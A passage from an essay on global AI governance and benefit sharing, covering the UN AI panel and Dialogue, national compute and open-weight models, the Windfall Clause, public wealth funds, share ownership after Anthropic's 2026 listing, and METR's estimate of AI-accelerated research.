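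More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, asked that these countries be fairly included in shaping how the world governs AI. The vote did not require any American company to change anything.

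IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* gives the members' nationalities. Sorted into the UN's five regional groups, the members compare with the world's population as follows.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 19% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 57% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
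| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 4% |
| Western Europe and others (including the US) | 15 | 37.5% | 12% |

Africa's share of the panel's members roughly matches its share of the population, while the Western group's is three times its population share and Asia-Pacific's is less than half. Azerbaijan belongs to the Eastern European group, whose three members come from Latvia, Poland and Russia. The panel looks even more Western when members are counted by where they work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that over half are based in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States. But the members are scientists serving in a personal capacity, so a Nigerian member does not speak for Nigeria.

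The UN's AI panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. It counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in major discussions on governing AI, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel also found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, as Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports. The panel has no power to demand the rest. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. A small country still gains a free assessment of risks that it could not afford to study itself.

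The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. In his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he described AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". He also called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries a "rounding error" compared with private investment of nearly half a trillion dollars a year.

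The result was a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw growing agreement on four points: AI could help development if countries build "capacity, not access alone"; gaps in computing, data and skills determine who benefits; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. A developer could agree with all four points without changing what it does.

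Tanner and colleagues report that some experts in a later discussion still saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape how the world governs AI. But that opportunity may be brief. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, and the panel's members serve until 2029.

### New Delhi, Paris and Bridgetown

Outside the UN, governments have discussed AI at a series of summits. The first three, at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, dealt largely with frontier risks, safety research and AI in the public interest. The fourth, which India hosted in February 2026, was the first in a Global Majority country. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* credits its New Delhi declaration for paying attention to sovereignty, access to computing and locally useful AI. Hosting let India change the subject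 of the talks, but the governments did not agree on a way to track whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments, and a developer that breaks one faces no penalty.

Some of the developers have signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Even if every signatory keeps its word, each company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate,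 and the two governments with most of the world's AI computing have promised nothing.

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres used it to call for a worldwide framework with common safety measures, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to apply the rules. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year. He raised it at the Security Council the next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council can bind governments, but the United States and China each have a veto. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade them.

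Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, proposed an approach that a government could take on its own. allAfrica reports that, in a public conversation at the summit, she agreed that if a developer's AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank's systems, the developer should compensate the bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to disconnect the developer's models in an emergency, and she wanted the right to stop using a system to be "a condition of the sale". Macron likewise suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market.

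Of all these proposals, conditions on sale come closest to giving countries real power over a frontier developer, because they take effect through national law and the company loses money if it refuses. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company might stop selling there. The African Union's 55 members have about 1.5 billion people, a market worth keeping. So far, though, the Union's 2024 AI strategy is non-binding, and Okolo and Raji count only about 13 African countries with a strategy or draft policy. A kill switch would also protect only the country that uses it. Barbados could disconnect a model from its banks but could not stop the company from training a more dangerous one.

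### Computers and models of their own

Countries that cannot get a useful seat may try to depend less on the big developers. They can start by sharing the cost of computers. Ten governments contributing $100 million each could pay for a billion-dollar training run that none of them could afford alone. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of specialised AI processors, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes similar schemes already under way. Brazil's national plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African "AI factory" develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies, so a hospital's bill does not rise when its currency falls against the dollar.

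A pool like this still needs imported equipment. US companies design most of the best AI processors, and the US government can block their sale to a buyer. A regional centre makes its members less dependent on a particular AI company, but they may remain just as dependent on the US government.

Most countries could adapt an existing model much more cheaply than they could train a new one. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A health ministry could train such a model further on local X-rays and keep patients' records in the country, and the supplier could not switch the model off. A university could do the same with speech recordings in Hausa or Haitian Creole if it had enough of them, but many languages have too few. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026), most AI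 systems fail most of the world's linguistic communities, partly because their languages lack the basic digital foundations needed to build training data.

Chatham House describes the resulting choice as one between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. The events of June 2026 gave buyers reason to worry about the American systems, and Tanner and colleagues report that many governments in an American-led partnership on technology supply chains are seeking reassurance that they will keep access to frontier models. A country that downloads a Chinese model keeps its copy, but a Chinese company chose the training data, decided what the model would refuse to discuss, and will decide whether to give away the next version. Some experts at the same discussion saw Chinese firms becoming less open under commercial pressure. A country that planned on a free successor might have to use an old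 model or pay for a new one.

China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presents as a way to help other countries build their own AI. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to create it. The experts noted that few African countries and no Western ones had joined, and that China had so far helped others more by releasing models than through diplomatic commitments. A country can reduce its dependence by using models from both sides, but it then has to pay people who understand both.

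Capacity might also help a government regulate. Many governments regulate aircraft and medicines that no local company could make, so experts quoted in KAS's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* go too far when they maintain that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. But governments do need inspectors, and testing a model costs far less than building one. According to a brief from the UN panel, tests that countries run in their own languages are valuable because they reveal where a system fails or is unsafe. A regulator in Haiti who could show that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Creole would have good grounds to keep it out of clinics, and evidence to bring to the next Dialogue.

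Owning computers doesn't protect a country from a catastrophe that begins elsewhere. An open-weight model in Hausa might improve schools in northern Nigeria without giving Nigerians any control over the risks that a frontier developer takes. They would still need a seat in a body that can stop a launch, and no existing body has that power.

### Whether governments speak for their poor

In practice, a country's seat goes to its government, and many of the diplomats in Geneva represented rulers whom their citizens could not remove. Rahimi-Midani (2025) argues in *Why the UN AI Panel Must Include Marginalized Voices* that Indigenous peoples, small farmers and fishing communities need a role of their own beyond negotiations between governments. For example, a fisherman would not want his only representative to be a government that had sold the rights to the waters he fishes.

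The problem can be worse with capacity, because a government that does not answer to its people could use its computers against them. Abungu and colleagues list lasting dictatorship among the dangers of highly capable AI. They want poor countries to have more influence over the technology, but a system that reads Hausa well can help a secret policeman as well as a teacher. Donors could reduce this risk by placing computing centres in universities or regional bodies instead of ministries, although a determined government could probably take them over.

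Whether a bad government represents its people depends on the issue. A dictator shares his people's interest in avoiding extinction, since he and his children would die too, but his interests may be opposed to theirs on surveillance or on who gets the profits from a data centre. His vote for stricter safety tests therefore deserves more trust than his request for computers. Excluding his country would not give its citizens better representatives, because American and Chinese officials would then make the decisions, and those citizens cannot vote them out either. Organisers could reserve places for people from outside government, and the Dialogue already admits campaigners and researchers.

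The poor may also have more urgent uses for the money. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. A government might do more good by spending $100 million on teachers than on a share in a computing pool, and such a share would do little for a family that needs food this month. Abungu and colleagues recognise that problems like these take up most of poor countries' attention and resources, but argue that these countries should prepare for AI anyway because it could make them worse. This argument supports cheap measures, such as training a few regulators to test models, better than it supports a national supercomputer.

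### Dangerous models and slow agreements

Wider access could help people who want to do harm. Guterres warned the Security Council that military uses of AI are within reach of armed groups as well as states. The leading states' restrictions therefore also protect people in poor countries, some of whom live near such groups. Open-weight models are the hardest to control, because their developer cannot take them back or see how people use them. If one turned out to be good at designing a virus, copies would already be on thousands of machines.

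Many useful kinds of AI capacity carry little of this danger. A speech model for Hausa or a laboratory that tests chatbots would not help anyone make a virus. For the most capable systems, Adan and colleagues consider structured access, under which the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a user. This is much safer, but it also lets the developer or its government cut off the health ministry. No arrangement can give a country full independence and also let someone abroad stop every misuse. A regional body that held the controls jointly with the developer might be a compromise, though both the country and the developer would have to trust it.

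Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, argues that excluding poor countries creates dangers because companies could move risky work to places with weaker rules, and because safeguards limited to some countries do little against risks that cross borders. The concern about moving work currently has limited relevance to frontier training, since only a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is outside the United States and China. It will matter more if companies build their next large data centres elsewhere.

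Bringing in more countries could also slow an urgent agreement. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue produce, among other things, a shared way of evaluating frontier AI, and judged that this would take several years. The UN's 193 members also want different things. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A negotiation that had to settle both could take longer than one about safety alone. If the next few models are as dangerous as some of their builders fear, a deal between the US and China this year might save more people in countries left out of it, such as Azerbaijan, than a fairer deal in 2030.

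But limiting talks to a few countries has not produced quick results so far. Trump and Xi's two meetings in the autumn of 2026 brought no announced agreement to limit how capable their companies' AI systems may be. The rivalry between the two governments is holding up such an agreement, and a small country such as Barbados can do little to ease or worsen that rivalry.

Chatham House suggests that smaller groups of willing countries should go ahead on particular problems and let others adopt the results. Costa Rica has proposed starting with common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports by 2027. Excluded countries could help write those technical standards now without delaying any talks between the two powers. If those talks produced a treaty, other governments could ask for the right to join it and help revise it, so that a text that two countries negotiated in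 an emergency would not bind the rest indefinitely.

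## The case for guaranteeing everyone a share of the gains

The girl in Azerbaijan could live well under AI treaties that her government did not help write, as long as she received enough of what AI produced. On this view, who controls advanced AI matters less than whether everyone gains from it. A seat at the talks or a national computing centre is useful only as a means of improving people's lives, and there may be quicker ways to do that. Benefit sharing means deliberately transferring AI's gains to people who would not receive them through the market. It could begin without a worldwide vote or a new treaty.

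Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities people already hold, so their argument doesn't depend on any one theory of justice. A libertarian and a socialist disagree about how much equality matters today, but both may have reason to care more about it if machines are about to make the economy fifty times larger. They call the method a "vector field" because it resembles drawing an arrow at every point on a map of political opinion to show which way the view at that point should shift.

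The criteria fall into four groups: efficiency, allocation, population (mainly the treatment of digital minds) and process. Three concern who gets what. "Universal benefit" means that everybody alive at the transition receives some share, in return for bearing the risk. "Epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity, means meeting needs that few people object to whenever this would take only a very small fraction of total resources. "Continuity" means keeping enough order that wealth and power do not concentrate or change hands more than necessary.

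Continuity does the least for people who start with nothing. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average at the expense of the rich. But they say that people who want to help the poor usually hope to narrow the gap, and would not be satisfied if a few poor people traded places with a few rich ones.

### When generosity becomes cheap

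Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year and provide excellent health care. The world economy of 2017 would have to double about six times to reach that size. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

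In such a world, a single rich country could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its income. Giving 10% instead would make little difference to the recipients, but they would remain poor if it gave nothing. The main aim should therefore be to rule out their getting nothing. Suppose one plan offers a coin flip between 10% and nothing, while another guarantees 0.1%. The coin flip gives fifty times as much on average, but the guarantee is better if 0.1% is enough for everyone to live well.

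The world can already afford to be quite generous. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and sharing 5% of it equally would give each person $750, which would raise the income of someone on $3 a day by about two-thirds. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the 800 million people below that line would cost two-thirds of 1% of world output, yet nobody has done it. If output grew to $6 quadrillion, the same payments would cost about 0.013% of it, and perhaps finance ministers would no longer object. But low cost has not been enough so far, which is a good reason to want a binding promise before the money arrives.

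Bostrom and colleagues also favour spreading power widely enough for everyone to keep a decent degree of control over their own circumstances. Their reason is that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives.

### Reasons to share

The girl's strongest claim comes from the risk that others impose on her. If a factory might poison a village, its owner owes the villagers something for the risk, especially since he cannot compensate anyone it kills. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", though they warn against applying it so heavily that it discourages useful experiments.

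People could not be fully compensated in advance. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so a 10% risk of death, the low end of Dario Amodei's estimate, would entitle each person to $1 million. Paying that to eight billion people would take 67 times the world's yearly output. The money could come only from the gains from AI, after people had faced the risk, and only survivors would collect it. Payment would also not amount to consent. In Häggström's example, a taxi driver who takes a passenger on a dangerous jump could not make it acceptable by paying the passenger after they land.

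Compensating people for the risk of an AI launch also favours the young, who could lose far more years of life than a dying patient, even if the patient's need is greater.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) defends a scheme for sharing AI profits with a different argument, based on need. Money usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, moving $1,000 from someone who earns $100,000 to someone who earns $1,000 benefits the recipient about 69 times as much as it harms the giver. This supports paying the poorest first, whereas the argument from risk supports paying everybody. A universal payment costs more, but officials do not have to decide who is poor enough, and a government would find it harder to cut off an unpopular minority.

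People might also deserve a share because developers trained their models on what millions of them wrote, drew and said. This argument is reasonable for a novelist but weak for a child who has never been online. A system that paid people for their data would give the most to those who had produced the most, and many of the poorest would get nothing.

The luck of birthplace is another reason to share the gains. Two equally gifted children, one born in San Francisco and the other in Lagos, have very different chances of owning part of an AI company, and neither did anything to deserve the difference. Bostrom and colleagues also argue from self-interest. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so almost everyone would benefit from agreeing now to share the proceeds, much as people insure their houses before a fire.

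The insurance argument has weakened since its publication in 2020. Most AI computing power is now in the United States, so an American investor has less reason to insure against a Brazilian victory. The leading companies might still insure one another, since any of them could lose. But the girl has no chance of winning, so she has nothing to offer them in exchange. Her claim has to rest on fairness, as in the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, where people choose the rules of a society without knowing which of its members they will be.

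### What builders and taxpayers can say against it

The people who build advanced AI can argue that it belongs to them. They did the work and risked their money, and some philosophers hold that people may keep whatever they acquire fairly, however much others need it. Robert Nozick, the best-known defender of that view, also thought that people who endanger others may owe them compensation. An AI company that puts eight billion people at risk without asking them has a weak case for owing them nothing, though its owners' work and investment may still entitle them to most of the profit.

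A second objection is that people will build less if they keep less of what they earn. This is a serious problem for high taxes on ordinary profits, but less serious for a levy on profits larger than any company has ever earned. An investor who thinks there is a 2% chance of such a fortune will not refuse to invest because she might have to give up a fifth of it. If the levy did discourage some investment, development would slow, which Häggström might welcome but a patient waiting for a cure would not.

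Governments also have special duties to their own citizens, as parents do to their children. An American senator may reasonably want to help an unemployed translator in Ohio before one in Manila. But a father who injures a pedestrian by driving dangerously cannot refuse to compensate him on the grounds that he has children to feed. Special duties can justify giving citizens a larger share of the gains, but they cannot justify giving nothing to foreigners who bore the same risk.

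The worry about dependence on donors is harder to answer. If a country plans its hospitals around an annual gift, the donor can threaten to withdraw it, and may not have to state the threat. How serious this is depends on what people receive and whether anyone can take it back.

### Computers, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), groups the options by what is shared. A donor can share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. It can share access to finished systems through apps, programming interfaces or open-weight models. Or it can share the proceeds through cash, stakes in companies or a global fund.

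Cash, access to AI systems and resources for building them suit different aims. A government that wants its country to develop its own AI needs resources, because money alone will not buy processors that the United States refuses to export. A clinic needs access to a working system, and a family that cannot pay for food needs cash.

The market may make some sharing unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues note that by January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states. But people still need a device, electricity and a connection to use it. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with applications for health, education and similar goals, since neither spreads dangerous capabilities. Governments have promised modest sums. An American partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for AI access and skills in developing countries,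 about 14 cents for each of the nearly 700 million people the report counts as extremely poor.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies sign a binding contract before anyone knows which of them will become enormously rich. Under this Windfall Clause, a company would donate part of its profits once they reached a certain fraction of the world's total output. The share donated would rise in steps, like income tax. Under their illustrative schedule, a company that earned $3 trillion before tax in a year when world output was $120 trillion would owe the following.

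| Slice of the company's profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion (up to 0.1% of world output) | 0% | nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion (0.1% to 1%) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion (above 1%) | 20% | $360 billion |

The total is about $371 billion, or 12% of the company's profit. The company would owe 50% of any profit above $12 trillion, a tenth of world output. It always keeps at least half of each additional dollar before tax, so it never has a reason to earn less. Divided among everyone alive, the $371 billion would come to $46 each. If it went only to the 800 million people on less than $3 a day, each would get about $460, enough to raise the income of someone at that line by more than 40%.

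Companies with ordinary success would owe almost nothing. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits would have exceeded the first slice, and they found none in history that would have reached the 20% rate. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Even if it earned that much every quarter and had no costs, its annual profit would be $68 billion and it would owe nothing.

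A group of companies could also become very rich together without owing anything. Ten companies with profits of $110 billion each would earn $1.1 trillion in total, yet each would fall below the first threshold. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. The project would rather spread the gains from the start. By the time a company earned 1% of world output, it might be able to hire enough lawyers and lobbyists to escape its promise.

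O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing would earn a company goodwill, attract idealistic engineers and reduce the risk that governments seize its assets. They argue that American law lets directors agree because such profits are unlikely, which keeps the expected cost low. That reasoning gets weaker as AI companies grow. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose more than twelvefold in a year, and a promise that cost shareholders almost nothing in 2020 could now cost them a great deal. Companies can also revise promises about profit, as OpenAI did when it dropped the cap on its investors' returns.

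### Funds that pay a dividend

A public wealth fund would avoid some of these problems by owning part of the AI industry before the windfall. A government buys shares, or accepts them in place of tax, and pays the income to its citizens. Alaska has done this with oil money since 1982 and typically pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. L. Epstein's *Lead, Own, Share* (2025) applies the idea of a sovereign wealth fund to transformative AI. In a 2025 working paper, Barnard and Hillebrandt consider using public debt as a hedge against unemployment caused by AI. A government that borrows to buy shares gains if they return more than the interest on the loan, but taxpayers still owe the money if the shares crash. Poor countries also usually pay higher interest than rich ones.

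A fund's payments depend on what the companies are worth, which at present is not much per person. The November share sale valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion. A fund that held 5% of the company for the whole world would own $75 billion of stock, or about $9 per person. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, everyone would receive 37 cents a year. Dividing the entire company equally would give each person less than $190. Funds like this are a bet that AI companies will become far more valuable, and they are most useful to people who can wait to see whether that happens.

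Azerbaijan has a state oil fund worth more than $60 billion, for about ten million people. If it put a tenth of that money into AI companies, about $600 would be invested on the girl's behalf. But she would have no right to receive it. Her government decides how to spend the fund's income, and her parents cannot vote that government out in a free election. A fund that paid each person directly, perhaps through a mobile phone account, would give her a much better guarantee.

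### Shares for anyone who can afford them

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy their shares. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Charities with a mission to benefit humanity would ideally hold a significant part of the stock. Bostrom presents this as an improved version of the present system and does not claim great confidence in it. Its advantages are that company law already exists and that powerful people around the world would have money at stake in keeping the arrangement peaceful.

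Bostrom argues that his model would spread the gains more evenly than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who make up 4.2% of humanity, shared all the gains equally, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

The calculation gives little information about how the poorest people would fare. Somebody who owns no shares gets nothing from share ownership, just as a foreigner gets nothing from the American project. A poor American would do much better if the government owned the project and divided the proceeds equally. Bostrom replies that governments would tax the profits, and that wealth funds, religious bodies and charities could buy shares for people who cannot. Both are possible, though his model also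 includes a promise by the host government never to impose special punitive taxes on the company. That promise reassures investors, but it could rule out a large emergency levy to help people who own nothing.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gives some idea of who takes part in practice. The company and some existing holders sold $81.34 billion of shares to the public at $83 each (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*). One share cost four weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that the company might reserve up to a fifth of the offering for individuals. The countries listed as having channels for individual buyers include Germany, France, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada (杨, 2026, *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络*). The list isn't exhaustive, but every country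 on it is rich. In Australia, investors had one week to apply (Information Age, 2026, *Australians get chance to buy into Anthropic IPO*).

The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17% above the offer price. Tully describes this as a windfall for large institutions and privileged individual investors. Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and others had also bought $26 billion of stock at the lower price in a private sale. Fortune, which published his article, reported that the public offering was set to make the average employee worth more than $40 million.

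The public's money also bought little control. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's reading of the prospectus, describes five classes of share and concludes that outside investors provide money but don't make the decisions. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the interests of people it affects against those of its shareholders. But in a listed company of this size, Delaware law lets only investors who together hold about $2 million of stock sue to enforce that duty. The board must consider the girl's interests, but she can't sue if it ignores them.

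Parry (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, points out that the share sale could affect jobs, corporate investment and the cost of technology, including for people who own no shares. Workers who lose their bargaining power to AI may be the people who most need a stake in it, and they will have less money to buy one.

Bostrom considers a future so rich that owning shares hardly matters. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone now alive could have about ten solar systems. He doubts that people should rely on this, because nobody knows how states, charities or today's philanthropists would behave in such a future. The owner would also have to be free to give, and a ruler who controlled the other galaxies might not allow it.

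### Buying safety, and keeping the upper hand

Sharing AI's benefits may also serve the interests of the countries that lead in AI. Dennis and colleagues describe how these countries could offer the benefits on condition that other countries accept safety standards, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered civilian nuclear technology alongside limits on its spread. Sharing could also persuade a rival to stop racing, because the rival would still get some of the benefits if it lost.

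Suppose a rival country has a 10% chance of winning the race and values victory at 100 units, so racing is worth 10 units to it. An offer of 15 units to stop is better, even ignoring the reduced danger of a catastrophe. But if the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will keep its word, the offer is worth 7.5 units and the rival will keep racing. Sharing AI technology can also backfire. If it raises the rival's chance of winning to 30%, racing becomes worth 30 units to the rival, and the leader must offer more than that to stop it. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology makes a race more intense in this way. Sharing money is usually safer, though a rival could spend it on processors.

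Sharing the gains to win other countries' cooperation does little for countries that threaten nobody. The United States might offer China a great deal to slow down. Some smaller countries can bargain with minerals, chip factories or votes at the United Nations, but if a poor country has none of these, others have no reason to seek its cooperation, however great its need.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing on these terms strengthens already powerful countries, because each gift ties a Global Majority country more closely to its American or Chinese supplier. Under earlier schemes, countries that supplied genetic material for medical research have usually not received the promised benefits, such as products developed for pandemics. The United Nations called for the exploration of outer space to benefit all humankind, but most poor countries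 still lack the technology to use space. Wiaterek and Snoeij want Global Majority countries to organise and bargain, and suggest that India could use its enormous market to demand better terms.

Wiaterek and Snoeij's examples show that people without bargaining power often fail to get what others promised them, but not that receiving money makes people weaker. A mother who gets $40 a month in her own account may depend less on a local official, a moneylender or a bad employer. Access to a model that the supplier can switch off is much closer than cash to the dependence Wiaterek and Snoeij describe.

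Someone still has to be able to enforce the payment. A country or company that became too powerful to punish could stop paying. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the company's home country broke its word. He also describes giving many countries cryptographic keys, so that, for example, any two-thirds of them could together halt the company's data centres. He intends these measures to protect shareholders, but the same keys could protect a dividend for everyone. They would also give the countries holding them some control over the technology, so even if only the gains matter, guaranteeing everyone a share requires giving countries a limited say in decisions about AI.

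### With five years left

A poor woman of eighty with heart disease can expect to live about five more years. A regional computing centre will probably open too late to help her. Access to an existing model could help her this year if a nurse can use it to choose among cheap medicines the clinic already stocks. Under the Windfall Clause, a company with a profit of $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion, or 48 cents for each person in the world. The 5% fund would pay her less than $2 over the rest of her life.

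Governments could pay her sooner by borrowing against later gains, or by paying the oldest and sickest first. If they could identify the 310 million people who will die in the next five years, giving each of them $1,000 a year would cost at most $310 billion annually, about a quarter of 1% of world output. That money would buy food, pain relief and existing treatments, but not a cure that nobody has invented. How the profits are divided doesn't change when superintelligence might find one. The billionaire with terminal cancer, who can already buy existing treatments, would therefore gain nothing from a dividend.

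Shares are useful to people with little time left because they can sell them. The price of a share today reflects profits that investors expect decades from now. If somebody gave the old woman a share worth $97, she could sell it to a younger person and spend the money on her care, although most of the profits would come after her death. But poor people who need cash quickly may sell for too little, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s, and the shares then end up with the rich again.

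The girl needs protection from that sale, because a bad harvest might force her parents to sell her shares long before they were worth much. A fund could meet both needs by giving everyone a stake they cannot sell while young and letting the old and the gravely ill sell theirs at a fair price.

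## Does rapid progress shut these groups out?

Bostrom's case for haste rests on the assumption that the benefits of superintelligence would reach the old, the sick and the poor soon enough to help them. His opponents mostly assume that a fast transition would leave these people behind. Both assumptions are about how technologies spread and how institutions behave, so evidence can count for or against them.

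Rapid progress could be too fast for the procedures that might give people a say. It could make their work and taxes unnecessary, which would give governments and companies less reason to care what they want. People who can pay could also get the benefits years before anyone else. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a dictator with a cure for cancer might distribute it to everyone within a month without consulting them on any decision.

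### How long it takes to ask people

In March 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, inviting people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. About 450 people deliberated online in small groups, and in July the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers. Other procedures took much longer. Ireland took 18 months to go from the first working session of its assembly on abortion to the referendum. The European Union's AI Act came into force 39 months after it was proposed. ChatGPT came out about halfway through that period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had not covered.

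METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Its staff studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They relied partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

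At 1.9 times the old pace, AI advances as much during an 18-month procedure as it used to in 34 months. The table applies METR's lowest, main and highest estimates to four real procedures. One is the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which was quick for a treaty.

| Procedure | Actual length | Months of progress at the old pace: low | Main | High |
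|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's online assembly, to a law | 4 months | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Ireland's abortion assembly, to a referendum | 18 months | 20 | 34 | 52 |
| Montreal Protocol, from first talks to entry into force | 25 months | 28 | 48 | 73 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 43 | 74 | 113 |

The main estimate is uncertain. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most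 informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check it.

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and continued human involvement, even though some parts of the work are becoming automated. Yet on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

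Both statements could be true. Suppose AI does a fifth of the steps in a research project ten times faster, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes 82% as long as before, which someone looking at the whole lab might not notice. If AI does half the steps ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long, close to the doubling METR reports. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The two labs may have automated different amounts of their work, or Google may have reached the same point a few months later.

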